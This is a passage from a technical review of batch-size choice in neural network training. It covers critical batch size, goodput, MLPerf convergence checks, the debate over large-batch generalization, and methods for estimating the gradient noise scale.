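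These losses are measured at equal tokens, so they do not give statistical efficiency directly. A loss of 2.637 at 2,016 sequences is only 3% worse than 2.563, but loss falls slowly as data grows, so closing even a small gap takes many tokens. The growth law Bergsma and colleagues fitted puts B_crit for a run of this length at about 2,000 sequences. On the standard curve, a batch of 2,016 sequences would then need about 21 billion tokens to match the loss that 252 sequences reached with 12.1 billion, and a batch of 8,064 would need more than 50 billion.

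### What distorts the ratios

Settings that suit one batch size can make others look worse. In the 610-million-parameter sweep, the default weight decay happened to be the best value at 252 sequences. With that default at every batch size, the gap between 252 and 8,064 sequences is 0.360, and tuning the weight decay shrinks it to 0.328. Tuning the learning rate, the usual advice, did not help at 8,064 sequences, but at 2,016 it helped more than tuning the weight decay. Bergsma and colleagues did not tune the two together across the whole range, so the true penalty for large batches may be a little smaller than the one in their table.

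The target loss matters even more, because the useful batch size rises as the loss falls. Sakip, Fuadi and colleagues (2026), in *COPUS*, timed a 3-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs at several fixed batch sizes. To reach a loss of 4.0, a batch of 128 sequences took 20.8 minutes and a batch of 16 took 12.4, so the larger batch was 68% slower. To reach 3.0, the larger batch took 55.7 minutes and the smaller one 69.4, so the larger batch was 20% faster. An efficiency figure is therefore hard to interpret without its target loss, and figures from short experiments tend to understate the benefit of large batches.

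The critical batch size also depends on how model quality is measured. In *Scaling Laws for Behavioral Foundation Models over User Event Sequences*, Brüel Gabrielsson (2026) trained models to predict a shopper's next action and fitted a separate B_crit for each measure of quality. It was 574 sequences for validation loss and 544 for how often the right answer was among the model's top ten guesses. Two measures that give more credit for ranking the right answer higher within the top ten gave 274 and 201. A batch of 512 sequences is therefore below the critical batch size for loss but about two and a half times the critical batch size for the strictest ranking measure.

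The step counts behind the 574 figure also show how untidy a sweep can be:

| Sequences per batch | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps to target loss | 7,700 | 3,250 | 1,950 | 1,450 | 1,300 | 1,550 |

The first doubling of the batch size more than halved the number of steps, and the last one increased it. Neither result fits the standard curve. One possible reason is that Brüel Gabrielsson scaled the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, which may not give the best value at either end of the sweep. Another is that these models learn to pick the right item from a pool of candidates drawn from the same batch, so a larger batch also makes the task harder. Language models do not have this complication, and the sweep is better evidence about the choice of metric than about the size of B_crit in general.

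### Goodput

Measuring hardware speed alone can mislead just as badly. In *Tula*, Tyagi and Wang (2026) timed one pass through the data for several image classifiers. AlexNet's time kept falling until the batch reached about 2,048 images, but at that size its test accuracy was 37%, compared with 82% at a batch size of 128.

Goodput combines the two kinds of efficiency:

goodput = throughput × statistical efficiency

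Throughput is the number of tokens the cluster processes per second, and goodput is the number it would need to process per second to learn as fast if the batch size caused no waste. Pollux, a 2021 system that shares a cluster among many training jobs, introduced goodput. Following Pollux, Sakip and colleagues estimate statistical efficiency from the gradient noise scale φ as (1 + φ) / (B + φ), where B is the batch size. This is the standard curve with a batch of one example as the baseline.

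Throughput rises with the batch size and then levels off, as the chips become busy. Sakip and colleagues use a simple model in which throughput is its maximum times B / (B + B_hw), where B_hw is the batch at which the cluster reaches half its top speed. Goodput is then highest at

B = √(B_hw × B_crit)

For example, a cluster might process at most 10 million tokens per second and have a B_hw of 1 million tokens, while the training run has a B_crit of 9 million tokens.

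| Batch size (tokens) | Throughput (tokens per second) | Statistical efficiency | Goodput (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5.0 million | 90% | 4.5 million |
| 3 million | 7.5 million | 75% | 5.6 million |
| 9 million | 9.0 million | 50% | 4.5 million |
| 36 million | 9.7 million | 20% | 1.9 million |

The best batch size is 3 million tokens, a third of B_crit. A run that needs at least 10 trillion tokens takes about 21 days at that size and about 26 days at either 1 million or 9 million. The 3-million-token run is also the cheapest, because the cluster is the same in each case.

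Suppose the developer now has four times as many chips. Each chip still needs the same amount of text to be fully used, so B_hw rises to 4 million tokens and maximum throughput to 40 million tokens per second. The best batch size doubles to 6 million tokens. At that size, throughput is 60% of its maximum and statistical efficiency is also 60%, so goodput is 14.4 million tokens per second. Four times the chips therefore make the run only 2.6 times as fast, even at the best batch size.

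The square root also reduces the effect of errors in estimating B_crit. If the developer overestimates B_crit by a factor of four, the formula gives 6 million tokens for the original cluster instead of 3 million, and goodput falls by only 9%. A developer who set the batch equal to the estimated B_crit would use 36 million tokens and lose about two thirds of the goodput. Real throughput is less smooth than in this model, because it jumps when a different way of splitting the neural network becomes the fastest.

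COPUS, a system built by Sakip and colleagues, applies this during training. It repeatedly estimates the noise scale, looks up the throughput of every feasible combination of batch size and parallelism in a table measured beforehand, and switches when another combination would raise estimated goodput by at least 10%. With COPUS, the 3-billion-parameter model reached a loss of 2.75 in 54.9 minutes, compared with 67.3 minutes for the best fixed batch size and 59.0 minutes for a method that adapted the batch size but not the parallelism. Across four setups with 8 to 32 GPUs, COPUS was on average 3.9% to 8.0% faster than the best alternative. All the runs used at most 328 million tokens, about a tenth of a token per parameter for the smallest model, so the results cover only the very beginning of training.

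Sakip and colleagues multiply goodput by √B in their formula, reasoning that Adam can use a higher learning rate with a larger batch. But the standard curve already assumes the best learning rate at each batch size, so the factor probably counts some of the gain twice. In the example above, it would move the best batch from 3 million tokens to about 12 million, where goodput without the factor is 30% lower than at 3 million.

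### MLPerf's reference convergence points

The industry consortium MLCommons runs MLPerf Training, a regular contest to train standard models quickly. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the score is the wall-clock time to reach a set quality target, so it depends on both hardware speed and statistical efficiency. To keep the contest mainly about hardware, MLCommons publishes reference convergence points, which record how many training samples a reference implementation needed to reach the target at a given batch size. According to Dell Technologies' *mlperf training introduction*, each entry is automatically checked against these records. If an entry converges in fewer samples than the reference did with the same settings, MLCommons adjusts its result.

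In a recent MLCommons benchmark, entrants train Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from random weights to a target of 3.3 on held-out text. They can choose the batch size, learning rate and warm-up length. *Llama3.1-8B converges faster than the RCPs*, a GitHub issue by psyhtest, reproduces the reference record for a batch of 32 samples of about 8,200 tokens each, or about 262,000 tokens in total. Over 20 runs, the reference needed between 196,608 and 233,472 samples to reach the target. The mean was 215,040 samples, or about 1.8 billion tokens and 6,720 steps.

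All 20 results are multiples of 12,288 samples, presumably because the reference evaluated the model only at that interval. The interval is 5.7% of the mean result, so a single pair of runs could not reliably detect a token overhead of 5%.

The company's own runs needed 180,576 samples on average, 16% fewer than the reference, and failed the check because they converged too fast. One proposed remedy was to lengthen the warm-up to slow convergence. Measured efficiency depends heavily on the baseline. If a larger batch needed 270,000 samples, its efficiency would be 80% relative to the reference but 67% relative to the company's faster runs.

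The benchmark also stops early. AMD, which entered it, describes it as the first part of training, when the loss is still falling fast. At 1.8 billion tokens, the model has trained on about 0.2 tokens per parameter. A batch size that is wasteful at that point may be efficient later in a full run.

Published times from the contest show how much each doubling of chips speeds up training. In MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026), the cloud company CoreWeave reports training the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 to the target in 5.54 minutes on 2,048 GPUs, 3.09 minutes on 4,096 and 2.02 minutes on 8,192. The first doubling made training 1.79 times as fast and the second 1.53 times. Overall, four times the GPUs gave 2.7 times the speed, or 69% of perfect scaling, though CoreWeave calls the scaling near-linear. The times alone do not show how much of the 31% shortfall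 came from slower communication and how much from extra samples. Separating the two requires the number of samples each run used.

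## Slower learning or a worse model: the dispute over generalization

Counting the extra tokens that a large batch needs to reach a target loss assumes that the large-batch run can reach it, which researchers have long doubted. One claim about large batches is that they learn more slowly, so a run needs more data to reach a given training loss. A separate claim, easily confused with the first, is that they produce worse models, which do as well on the training data but make more mistakes on new data. A developer in a hurry can choose to make up for slower learning with more compute. A worse model would be a harder limit, because no amount of compute would recover the lost quality.

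### Sharp minima

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, argued that large batches lead to worse models. They trained six classifiers of images and speech sounds with two batch sizes, 256 examples and 10% of the training set. Each network trained five times at each size, until its training loss stopped improving. At both sizes the networks ended up classifying at least 98% of the training examples correctly, but the large batch did worse on test examples every time:

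| Network and task | Batch of 256 | Batch of 10% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, handwritten digits | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Fully connected, speech sounds | 64.0% | 59.5% |
| Shallow convolutional, photos in 10 categories | 80.0% | 77.3% |
| Deep convolutional, photos in 10 categories | 89.2% | 87.3% |
| Shallow convolutional, photos in 100 categories | 49.6% | 46.5% |
| Deep convolutional, photos in 100 categories | 63.1% | 57.8% |

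Their explanation was based on the shape of the loss around the final weights. In a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely change the loss. In a sharp minimum, the loss rises steeply in some directions. The loss on new data is like a slightly shifted copy of the training loss, so weights at a sharp minimum of the training loss may have a much higher loss on new data. In this account, small batches avoid sharp minima because their noisy gradients knock the weights out.

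To measure sharpness, Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around the final weights for the highest training loss. The loss rose 9 to 220 times as much for the large-batch models. They also switched some runs from small to large batches partway. Switching early did not help, but switching later gave good test accuracy. This is consistent with noise mattering mainly before the weights reach a wide valley.

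One of their own experiments counts against this explanation. When they added rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images to the training data, the large batch did better than the small one on two of four networks and came within 1.5 points on the others, even though its minima were still sharp. Sharpness also depends on how the network is parameterized, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017). In many networks, one can multiply the weights going into a unit by 1,000 and divide the weights coming out of it by 1,000 without changing the network's output for any input, yet the minimum can become far sharper. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) found that both sharp and flat models can generalize perfectly on synthetic tasks. These results make sharpness a doubtful explanation for the accuracy gap, though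 the gap itself was real.

### Too few updates

In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) attributed the worse generalization of large-batch training to too few weight updates. Researchers usually compared batch sizes over the same number of epochs, or passes through the training data, so large batches got far fewer updates. Keskar and colleagues had trained until the loss stopped improving, but Hoffer and colleagues found that stopping then can be too early. Continued training at a high learning rate improves a model's eventual accuracy even while its validation error looks flat.

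They then closed the gap one change at a time. For ResNet-44, an image classifier, on photos in 10 categories:

- a batch of 128 gave 92.8% accuracy, and a batch of 4,096 with the same settings gave 86.1%;
- a higher learning rate raised the large batch to 89.3%;
- "ghost" batch normalization raised it to 90.5%. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using averages over the batch, and the ghost version takes those averages over groups of 128 examples;
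- training for as many updates as the small-batch run raised it to 93.1%.

With all three changes, the large batch beat the small one on five of six networks and came within 0.2 points on the sixth. This is strong evidence that large batches don't inevitably produce worse models. But making as many updates with a batch 32 times as large means processing 32 times as much data, so the run would be no faster even on 32 times the chips. Hoffer and colleagues acknowledged that they had not shown large batches could save time.

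### ImageNet in one hour

*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal, Dollár and colleagues, 2017) soon showed that large-batch training could match the accuracy of small-batch training. The team, at Facebook, trained the image classifier ResNet-50 on ImageNet's 1.28 million training images for 90 epochs. With a batch of 256 images on 8 GPUs, training took 29 hours and the validation error was 23.60%. With a batch of 8,192 images on 256 GPUs, training took one hour and the error was 23.74%, within about one standard deviation of the small-batch result.

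*Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* (Goyal et al., 2017), which trained the network in one hour, raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size and built up to the full rate over the first five epochs. Without this warm-up, the validation error was 24.84%, compared with about 23.7% with it. The training error was also about 2 points higher, so the model had learned less from the training images. With a batch of 16,384 images, the validation error rose to 24.79%, again with a visible gap in training error. Both failures look like slow learning rather than poor generalization. *Extremely Large Minibatch SGD* (Akiba, 2017) later used further adjustments to train the same network in 15 minutes with a batch of about 32,000 on 1,024 GPUs. Its accuracy was 74.9%, roughly 1.4 points below that of the one-hour run.

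Goyal and colleagues also tested whether more data would raise the limit. With about five times as many images, the error still began to rise at about the same batch size.

### Thirty-five workloads

Shallue and colleagues suspected that much of the disagreement came from how each team set up its comparison. Keskar and colleagues kept the same learning rate for both batch sizes, and Goyal and colleagues set the learning rate by a rule instead of searching for the best value at each size. The training budget also matters, because a fixed number of epochs favors small batches, which make more updates, while a fixed number of updates favors large batches, which see more data.

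To avoid these problems, Shallue and colleagues measured the number of training steps needed to reach a fixed error on new data. They tested 35 workloads, each a combination of model, data set and training algorithm, with data sets from 45,000 images to about 26 billion sentences. For most workloads they ran 100 trials at every batch size, varying the learning rate, momentum and any learning-rate schedule, and used the result of the fastest trial. If the best settings lay near the edge of the search range, they searched again over a new range. In all they trained 168,160 models.

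Every workload had the same three regimes, roughly matching the standard trade-off curve: perfect scaling, where doubling the batch halves the number of steps, then diminishing returns, and finally no further gain. Perfect scaling ended at batch sizes from 16 to 8,192 examples, depending on the workload, and the largest useful batch ranged from about 512 to 65,536. The optimizer accounted for some of the difference. For a small image classifier, adding momentum, which carries part of each update into the next, raised the limit of perfect scaling from 16 to 256 examples. Narrow transformers could use larger batches than wide ones, while dataset size had no consistent effect. Shallue and colleagues could not predict the limits for a new workload without a compute-intensive sweep.

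Shallue and colleagues found no evidence that large batches make models worse on new data. On two small image data sets, where they trained for up to 25 hours per trial, the best error was almost the same at every batch size. On ImageNet, however, ResNet-50 could not reach their target of 25% error with more than 16,384 images per batch until they added label smoothing, which trains a model to be slightly less than certain of the right answer. Label smoothing reduced the error by up to one percentage point at large batch sizes and made no visible difference at small ones. The gradient noise from small batches therefore seems to discourage overfitting, but other methods of discouraging it, known as regularization, can replace that noise.

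They acknowledged weaknesses in their protocol. They chose the search ranges by hand, and the fastest of 100 trials is a noisy statistic. Smith, Elsen and De (2020), in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, found a gap that careful tuning did not remove. They gave an image classifier 9,725 updates at every batch size and searched for the best learning rate each time. Test accuracy was 94.9% with a batch of 2,048 and 92.5% with 16,384, although the larger batch reached a lower training loss. By then the larger-batch run had seen the 50,000 training images about 3,200 times, and the smaller-batch run about 400 times. Other training methods may still close such a gap. *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021) reports that training on the whole data set at every step, with no gradient noise, can match small-batch training on the same images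 if explicit regularization replaces the noise.

### Why one pass turns it into a question of tokens

Most of these experiments went through the same data dozens or thousands of times, which gives a model the chance to memorize it. Language-model pretraining mostly uses each token once, so the loss on each batch, computed before the model updates on it, measures how well the model does on new text. A model trained with large batches can still learn less per token, but it has no repeated examples to overfit.

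Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Implicit Bias*, tested this with a small version of GPT-2 and two image classifiers. When the models trained on the same data repeatedly, the large-batch models led at first but later stalled, and the small-batch models overtook them. In a single pass (or, for ImageNet, ten passes over randomly altered images), the large-batch models stayed ahead at every step count. Vyas and colleagues then enlarged the batch partway through some small-batch runs. The loss dropped sharply and then followed almost the same curve as a run that had used the large batch from the start, so the small-batch run had been behind on the same path.

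The result is less obvious than it sounds, because weight decay, also a form of regularization, sometimes helped even in a single pass over the data. The evidence comes from small models, but it supports treating batch size in ordinary pretraining as a matter of efficiency, where the disadvantage to a developer is the extra tokens needed for training.

### Training on the same text many times

The dispute over generalization becomes relevant again when a developer has more compute than text, and regularization becomes much more useful. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a 300-million-parameter model trained on 200 million tokens of text did best after 8 passes with the default weight decay. With 16 times the weight decay, it did best after 16 passes and reached a lower loss. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) found that stronger weight decay raises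 the loss when training makes a single pass over the data, so it helps only when the data repeat.

In October 2026, Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, added batch size to the search. Min trained models with 153 million, 474 million and 1.5 billion parameters on a pool of 1 billion tokens of filtered web text. At each batch size, Min tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes. The largest model gave these results, with 4,096 tokens per sequence:

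| Sequences per batch | Tokens per batch | Best number of passes | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 66,000 | 20 | 3.017 |
| 32 | 131,000 | 20 | 3.001 |
| 64 | 262,000 | 20 | 2.977 |
| 128 | 524,000 | 16 | 2.998 |
| 256 | 1.0 million | 12 | 3.037 |
| 512 | 2.1 million | 8 | 3.124 |

A batch of 64 sequences was best for all three models. For the largest model, this is a fifth to a third of the batch size that two formulas fitted to single-pass training would give for the same compute. When Min repeated the test on three separate pools of text, 64 was best on each, and results varied much less between pools than between batch sizes.

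With more passes over the data, the 512-sequence runs reached a lower training loss than the 64-sequence runs but a higher validation loss. This fits Keskar and colleagues' argument that large batches produce a worse model, not just slower learning. Very small batches had a different problem. A batch of 16 makes four times as many updates per pass as a batch of 64, and Min found that the extra updates eventually caused overfitting.

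Three changes to the training recipe delayed overfitting:

- *Repacking.* Before each pass, Min shuffled the documents and cut them into new sequences, so the model never saw quite the same sequence twice. This lowered the loss from 3.124 to 3.064 at 512 sequences, but only from 2.977 to 2.971 at 64.
- *Tied embeddings.* The model used one shared table of numbers both to read tokens in and to predict the next one. This did almost nothing by itself.
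- *Weight decay on that table.* Many training programs exempt it. Combined with the other two changes, this brought the loss to 2.946 at 64 sequences and 3.030 at 512.

The 1.5-billion-parameter model now kept improving for 32 passes instead of 20, and the smallest for 240 instead of 112. The gap between the two batch sizes shrank from 0.147 to 0.084. The best batch size for the two smaller models doubled to 128 sequences, probably because the new recipe partly replaced the effect of gradient noise. Adding artificial noise to large-batch updates did not work, because the gradients spiked and training became unstable.

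### More GPUs or more time

Min then mapped the lowest loss for each combination of GPU count and deadline, with deadlines measured in optimizer steps. Each GPU handled a fixed number of sequences at a time, so more GPUs meant a larger batch. With a deadline of 8,000 steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did best on 64 GPUs, because a large batch processed more text in that time. With 32,000 steps, a smaller batch on 16 GPUs gave a lower loss. Each map has a boundary where the model reaches the lowest loss Min found at any batch size. Beyond it, neither more GPUs nor more time lowers the loss.

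Extra GPUs can still make a run finish sooner if they are used to shorten each step instead of enlarging the batch. In Min's simulation of Nvidia H100 chips, using eight times as many GPUs made the 1.5-billion-parameter run 2.7 times as fast, with the same batch and therefore the same loss. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the speedup never exceeded 3.75 times.

The need for many small steps could become severe at larger scale. In the formulas Min fitted to the results, ten times as much unique text raises the best number of passes about 3.2 times but the best batch size only about 2.3 times, so the number of steps grows about 14-fold. For a 70-billion-parameter model with 10 trillion unique tokens, the formulas give 214 passes with batches of 1,536 sequences, or about 340 million steps. At 2.1 seconds per step, that would take 22.6 years on 6,144 GPUs.

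Min offers this as an illustration rather than a forecast. The text is over 3,000 times larger than any pool in the experiments, and the batch-size formula is based on twelve data points. The experiments also left out mixture-of-experts models, where Min thinks the conclusions are especially likely to change.

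## Estimating the critical batch size without full training sweeps

Researchers can run full sweeps only on small models. A sweep of 40 runs as long as Beam's would take about 2.4 years on the same cluster, and the runs with the smallest batches would take far longer than the others. The developer also needs to know the critical batch size before the main run starts.

Sweeps take a lot of compute even at small scale. Aach and colleagues spent about 200,000 GPU-hours on the OpenGNS collection of 433 runs, and they still skipped the smallest batches for their two largest language models because training would have taken too long. The largest of those models had 1 billion parameters and trained on 20 billion tokens, using about 1/28,000 of Beam's compute.

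A developer can estimate the critical batch size with less compute than a full sweep by calculating the gradient noise scale from gradients that a data-parallel run already produces, or by continuing training briefly from a saved checkpoint at several batch sizes. For language models, the two methods have given estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

### The noise scale from gradient norms

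The simplified noise scale is tr(Σ)/|G|², the total variance of the individual gradients divided by the squared length of the true gradient. Nobody can observe either quantity directly, but McCandlish and colleagues showed how to get both from two measurements. Noise makes a measured gradient longer. For a batch of B tokens, on average,

squared length of g = |G|² + tr(Σ)/B

A data-parallel run computes gradients at two batch sizes in every step. Each worker's own gradient comes from its share of the batch, B_small, and the all-reduce gives the gradient for the whole batch, B_big. If n_small and n_big are the squared lengths before and after the all-reduce, solving the two equations gives

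- tr(Σ) = (n_small − n_big) / (1/B_small − 1/B_big)
- |G|² = (B_big × n_big − B_small × n_small) / (B_big − B_small)

For example, suppose eight workers process 1 million tokens each, and the gradient's squared length is 1.1 before the all-reduce and 0.225 after it. Then tr(Σ) is 0.875 / 0.000000875, which is 1 million, and |G|² is (8 × 0.225 − 1.1) / 7, which is 0.1. The noise scale is 1 million divided by 0.1, which is 10 million tokens. If the critical batch size equals the noise scale, this run's batch of 8 million tokens has a statistical efficiency of 56%.

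This takes almost no extra compute, but the result is noisy because |G|² is a small difference between two larger numbers. If the second reading were 0.235 instead of 0.225, the estimate would drop to 8.9 million tokens. McCandlish and colleagues therefore keep separate running averages of tr(Σ) and |G|² and divide the first by the second only at the end. The learning rate also has to be close to its best value, because a rate that is too low inflates the noise scale.

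Some researchers measure the gradient of each example separately, which gives less noisy estimates but needs custom GPU code. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) reduces the work by using only the gradients from a transformer's normalization layers, which rescale the signals inside the network and hold few of its weights.

### Predictions and measurements in 2018

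McCandlish and colleagues compared the noise scale with critical batch sizes from full sweeps. Both figures are averages over a training run:

| Task | Unit | Measured critical batch size | Noise scale | Ratio of noise scale to measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying handwritten digits | images | 200 | 900 | 4.5 |
| Classifying house numbers | images | 500 | 4,000 | 8 |
| Classifying photos in 10 categories | images | 900 | 2,000 | 2.2 |
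| Classifying ImageNet photos | images | 15,000 | 30,000 | 2 |
| Generating house numbers | images | 200 | 10 | 0.05 |
| Predicting text | tokens | 100,000 | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Playing Dota 2, one against one | observations | 3 million | 300,000 | 0.1 |

The noise scale overestimated the critical batch size for every image classifier and underestimated it for image generation and Dota. The largest error was 20-fold. McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for the pattern. The estimate was good for text, but this is weak evidence about current models because the text model was a single-layer recurrent network that read 20 tokens at a time.

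For house-number classification, they also measured the full noise scale, which takes curvature into account. They did this by trying steps of many lengths along gradients from batches of different sizes and recording the best improvement in loss. The result was closer to the measured critical batch size than the simplified scale was, but the method is too slow for routine use.

Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) report in *Critical Batch Size Revisited* that OpenAI went on to use the simplified noise scale when training GPT-3, but they doubt that anyone should rely on it, because the formula assumes plain gradient descent and equal curvature in all directions. Without those assumptions, it is unclear what factor would convert a noise scale into a critical batch size, or whether a constant factor exists.

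### Branched training

Merrill and colleagues instead tested larger batches directly on OLMo 1B and 7B, language models from the Allen Institute for AI with public training data and checkpoints. Their method, branched training, has four steps:

1. Take a checkpoint from an existing run, with its batch size and learning rate.
2. Start several copies, multiplying the batch size by a different factor k in each and the learning rate by √k.
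3. Train every copy on the same 2 billion tokens and record its smoothed loss.
4. Keep the largest batch whose loss is at most 0.01 higher than that of any smaller batch.

The loss jumps when the batch size changes because Adam's running averages still reflect the old batches. Training each copy for 2 billion tokens gives the loss time to recover. The method assumes that a copy that has recovered by then will keep matching the smaller batches. Eight copies use 16 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the 4 trillion used to train the original OLMo 1B.

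The critical batch size started near zero, rose quickly and then levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The pattern was similar for both models. "Near zero" is relative, since the smallest batch tested at the start of training was 64 documents, about 260,000 tokens. The critical batch size for OLMo 1B reached 2,048 documents after about 168 billion tokens of training and 4,096 after about 503 billion. Merrill and colleagues used these measurements to design a run that starts with small batches and enlarges them.

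They also computed the noise scale at many checkpoints, using batches of 1 and 64 documents. It was several orders of magnitude below the branched-training result and, for the 7B model, did not follow the same trend. They concluded that the noise scale does not reliably estimate the critical batch size.

### How wrong is the noise scale?

Aach and colleagues found a smaller discrepancy in November 2026. They swept batch size and learning rate for language models, image classifiers and diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They compared the noise scale with the 20% batch size at each target loss. The noise scale underestimated the 20% batch size for the language and diffusion models and overestimated it for the classifiers, as in 2018, but the gap for language models was well short of orders of magnitude.

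The noise scale predicts B_crit, which on the standard curve is five times the batch size at which the overhead is 20%. Even a perfect noise scale would therefore look about five times too high in this comparison. That probably explains much of the result for classifiers, where the gap largely closed when Aach and colleagues allowed an overhead of 50% instead of 20%. For language models, the same correction makes the shortfall larger.

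It seems plausible that the noise scale underestimates B_crit by a factor of four to eight. In Aach and colleagues' well-tuned language-model runs, the noise scale ended between 0.5 million and 1 million tokens after 20 billion tokens of training. The growth law that Bergsma and colleagues fitted to their sweeps gives a B_crit of about 4 million tokens for a run of 12 billion. The comparison is rough because the models and data differ.

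Aach and colleagues suggest that uneven curvature is one reason. The simplified noise scale weights every direction equally, but noise does the most harm in directions where the loss curves sharply. Suppose the gradient has two parts, one in a direction with 1,000 times the curvature of the other. The high-curvature part makes up 1% of the squared gradient and has a noise scale of 10 million tokens, while the low-curvature part has a noise scale of 1 million. The simplified formula gives 1.1 million tokens for the whole gradient, and the full formula gives 9.2 million. If the high-curvature part had the smaller noise scale, the simplified formula would give too high a value, so uneven curvature could explain both underestimates and overestimates. Uneven word frequencies are a known source of this kind of curvature in language models.

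*The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) gives further evidence that a few steep directions matter a lot. In one experiment, increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through pretraining a language model raised the loss compared with continuing at the small batch size. Keeping small-batch updates in only the steepest 0.001% of directions removed up to 59.5% of this gap over the next 8% of training. Keeping them in an equally large random set of directions barely helped.

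The other explanation concerns the branched-training test. Aach and colleagues point out that the test checks whether the loss recovers, not how many extra tokens a larger batch needs, and that it therefore comes closer to measuring the maximum stable batch size.

A simple calculation supports them. On the invented small-batch curve used earlier, L = 1.9 + 1.4 × D^(−0.3) with D in billions of tokens, training on 2 billion more tokens lowers the loss by about 0.04 at 10 billion tokens but by only 0.0003 at 500 billion, far less than the 0.01 tolerance. At 500 billion tokens, a copy that learned nothing from its 2 billion tokens would pass the test, as long as the larger batch and higher learning rate did not raise its loss. On this curve, the test cannot detect slow learning after about 30 billion tokens. The later OLMo measurements, including the plateau, are therefore better evidence about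 stability than about efficiency.

However, the test's permissiveness probably does not explain a gap of several orders of magnitude. Bergsma and colleagues estimated a B_crit of 9.4 million tokens for a 3.3-billion-parameter model trained on less than 100 billion tokens, so 16.8 million is plausible for a much longer run. Most of the gap must come from the low noise scale in the OLMo measurements.

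The batch sizes of 1 and 64 documents may be part of the trouble. If the true noise scale were 4,096 documents, the estimator would compute |G|² by subtracting 4,097 from 4,160 and dividing by 63, in units where |G|² is 1. An error of about 1.5% in either number could reduce the result to zero or double it. Merrill and colleagues averaged over 4,096 batches to reduce such errors, and some of the individual estimates of |G|² were negative. But such errors should go in both directions, so they do not explain why the estimates were consistently low.

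The noise scale does have the practical advantage of being repeatable. When Aach and colleagues repeated their image-classification runs with a second random seed, the noise scale was almost identical, while the measured critical batch size changed by a small factor. They also found similar noise scales across model sizes at the same loss. A developer could therefore run a sweep on a small model, find the ratio of its critical batch size to its noise scale, and apply that ratio to a larger model. Nobody has shown that the ratio holds for models above 1 billion parameters, or at the much lower losses that large models reach.

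### When the learning rate stays constant

Estimates of the critical batch size also depend on how the learning rate changes with the batch. Many developers now hold the learning rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied the constant phase by training five models with 122 million to 1 billion parameters, at batch sizes from about 64,000 to 7.5 million tokens, with the same learning rate throughout.

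At first, smaller batches reached a given loss with fewer tokens, as the standard curve predicts. Later the loss curves crossed, and larger batches needed fewer tokens. Zhou and colleagues therefore argue that the critical batch size is the wrong concept for this phase. They replace it with two batch sizes, the smallest that can reach a target loss and the one that reaches it with the fewest tokens. Both grow as the target loss falls.

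The crossing is expected when every batch size uses the same learning rate. With small batches, the noise in each update eventually keeps the loss from falling further, and a lower learning rate would reduce that noise. The standard curve assumes the best learning rate for each batch size, so these results do not refute it. But they show that a developer who fixes the learning rate for other reasons cannot rely on a critical batch size estimated from runs where the learning rate was tuned for each batch size.

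Tao and colleagues describe a related limitation of branched training. The test assumes that the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size, so it identifies a useful batch size but not the best learning rate for it. If the square-root rule is wrong for a particular model, a larger batch may fail the test only because its learning rate is unsuitable.

### Noise scales for other optimizers

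For sign descent, the simplified relative of Adam, Naganuma and colleagues define the noise scale as

B_sign = (sum of σᵢ)² / (sum of |Gᵢ|)²

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of the individual gradients for weight i and Gᵢ is the true gradient for that weight. The ordinary noise scale sums squares instead, so a few weights with large gradients can dominate it. Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount, so weights with small gradients matter more. Suppose that one weight in 100 has a gradient ten times as large as the others, and that σᵢ is 1,000 times that large gradient for every weight. The ordinary noise scale is then 50 million tokens and B_sign is 84 million.

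Spectral descent, a simplified relative of Muon, treats a layer's weights as a matrix. It splits the gradient matrix into separate directions and gives them all equal strength in the update. Its noise scale has the same form as B_sign, but with sums over the strengths of these directions instead of over individual weights.

To estimate either quantity, Naganuma and colleagues treat the gradients of all the workers as separate samples. With R workers and a total batch of B, the variance for each weight is

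σᵢ² = B/(R − 1) × (average squared worker gradient − squared average gradient)

In the basic data-parallel setup, the sign version requires memory for one extra copy of the gradient on each GPU and a second all-reduce.

The theory also suggests why an optimizer like Adam might tolerate batches well above its noise scale. The lower bound for sign descent reaches half the maximum progress per step only at about 12 times B_sign, though the true multiple could be much smaller. A difference in optimizers cannot be why the noise scale is too low for language models and too high for classifiers, because Aach and colleagues trained all their models with AdamW, a common version of Adam.

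Because the multiple is uncertain, Naganuma and colleagues tune it by experiment and let the batch grow in proportion to the noise scale. They tested this on a 160-million-parameter Llama model that trained on 3.2 billion tokens, with ten random seeds. Signum is sign descent with momentum. The table gives the final validation loss:

| Optimizer | Constant 64 sequences | Constant 256 sequences | Growing with the ordinary noise scale | Growing with the matching noise scale |
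|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signum | 3.374 | 3.446 | 3.384 | 3.371 |
| AdamW | 3.299 | 3.323 | 3.313 | 3.303 |
| Muon | 3.304 | 3.341 | 3.318 | 3.306 |

With the matching noise scale, all three optimizers either beat the loss from training at a constant batch size of 64 sequences or came within 0.004 of it. They reached the best loss of the constant-batch runs in about two thirds fewer steps. The ordinary noise scale gave a slightly higher loss each time.

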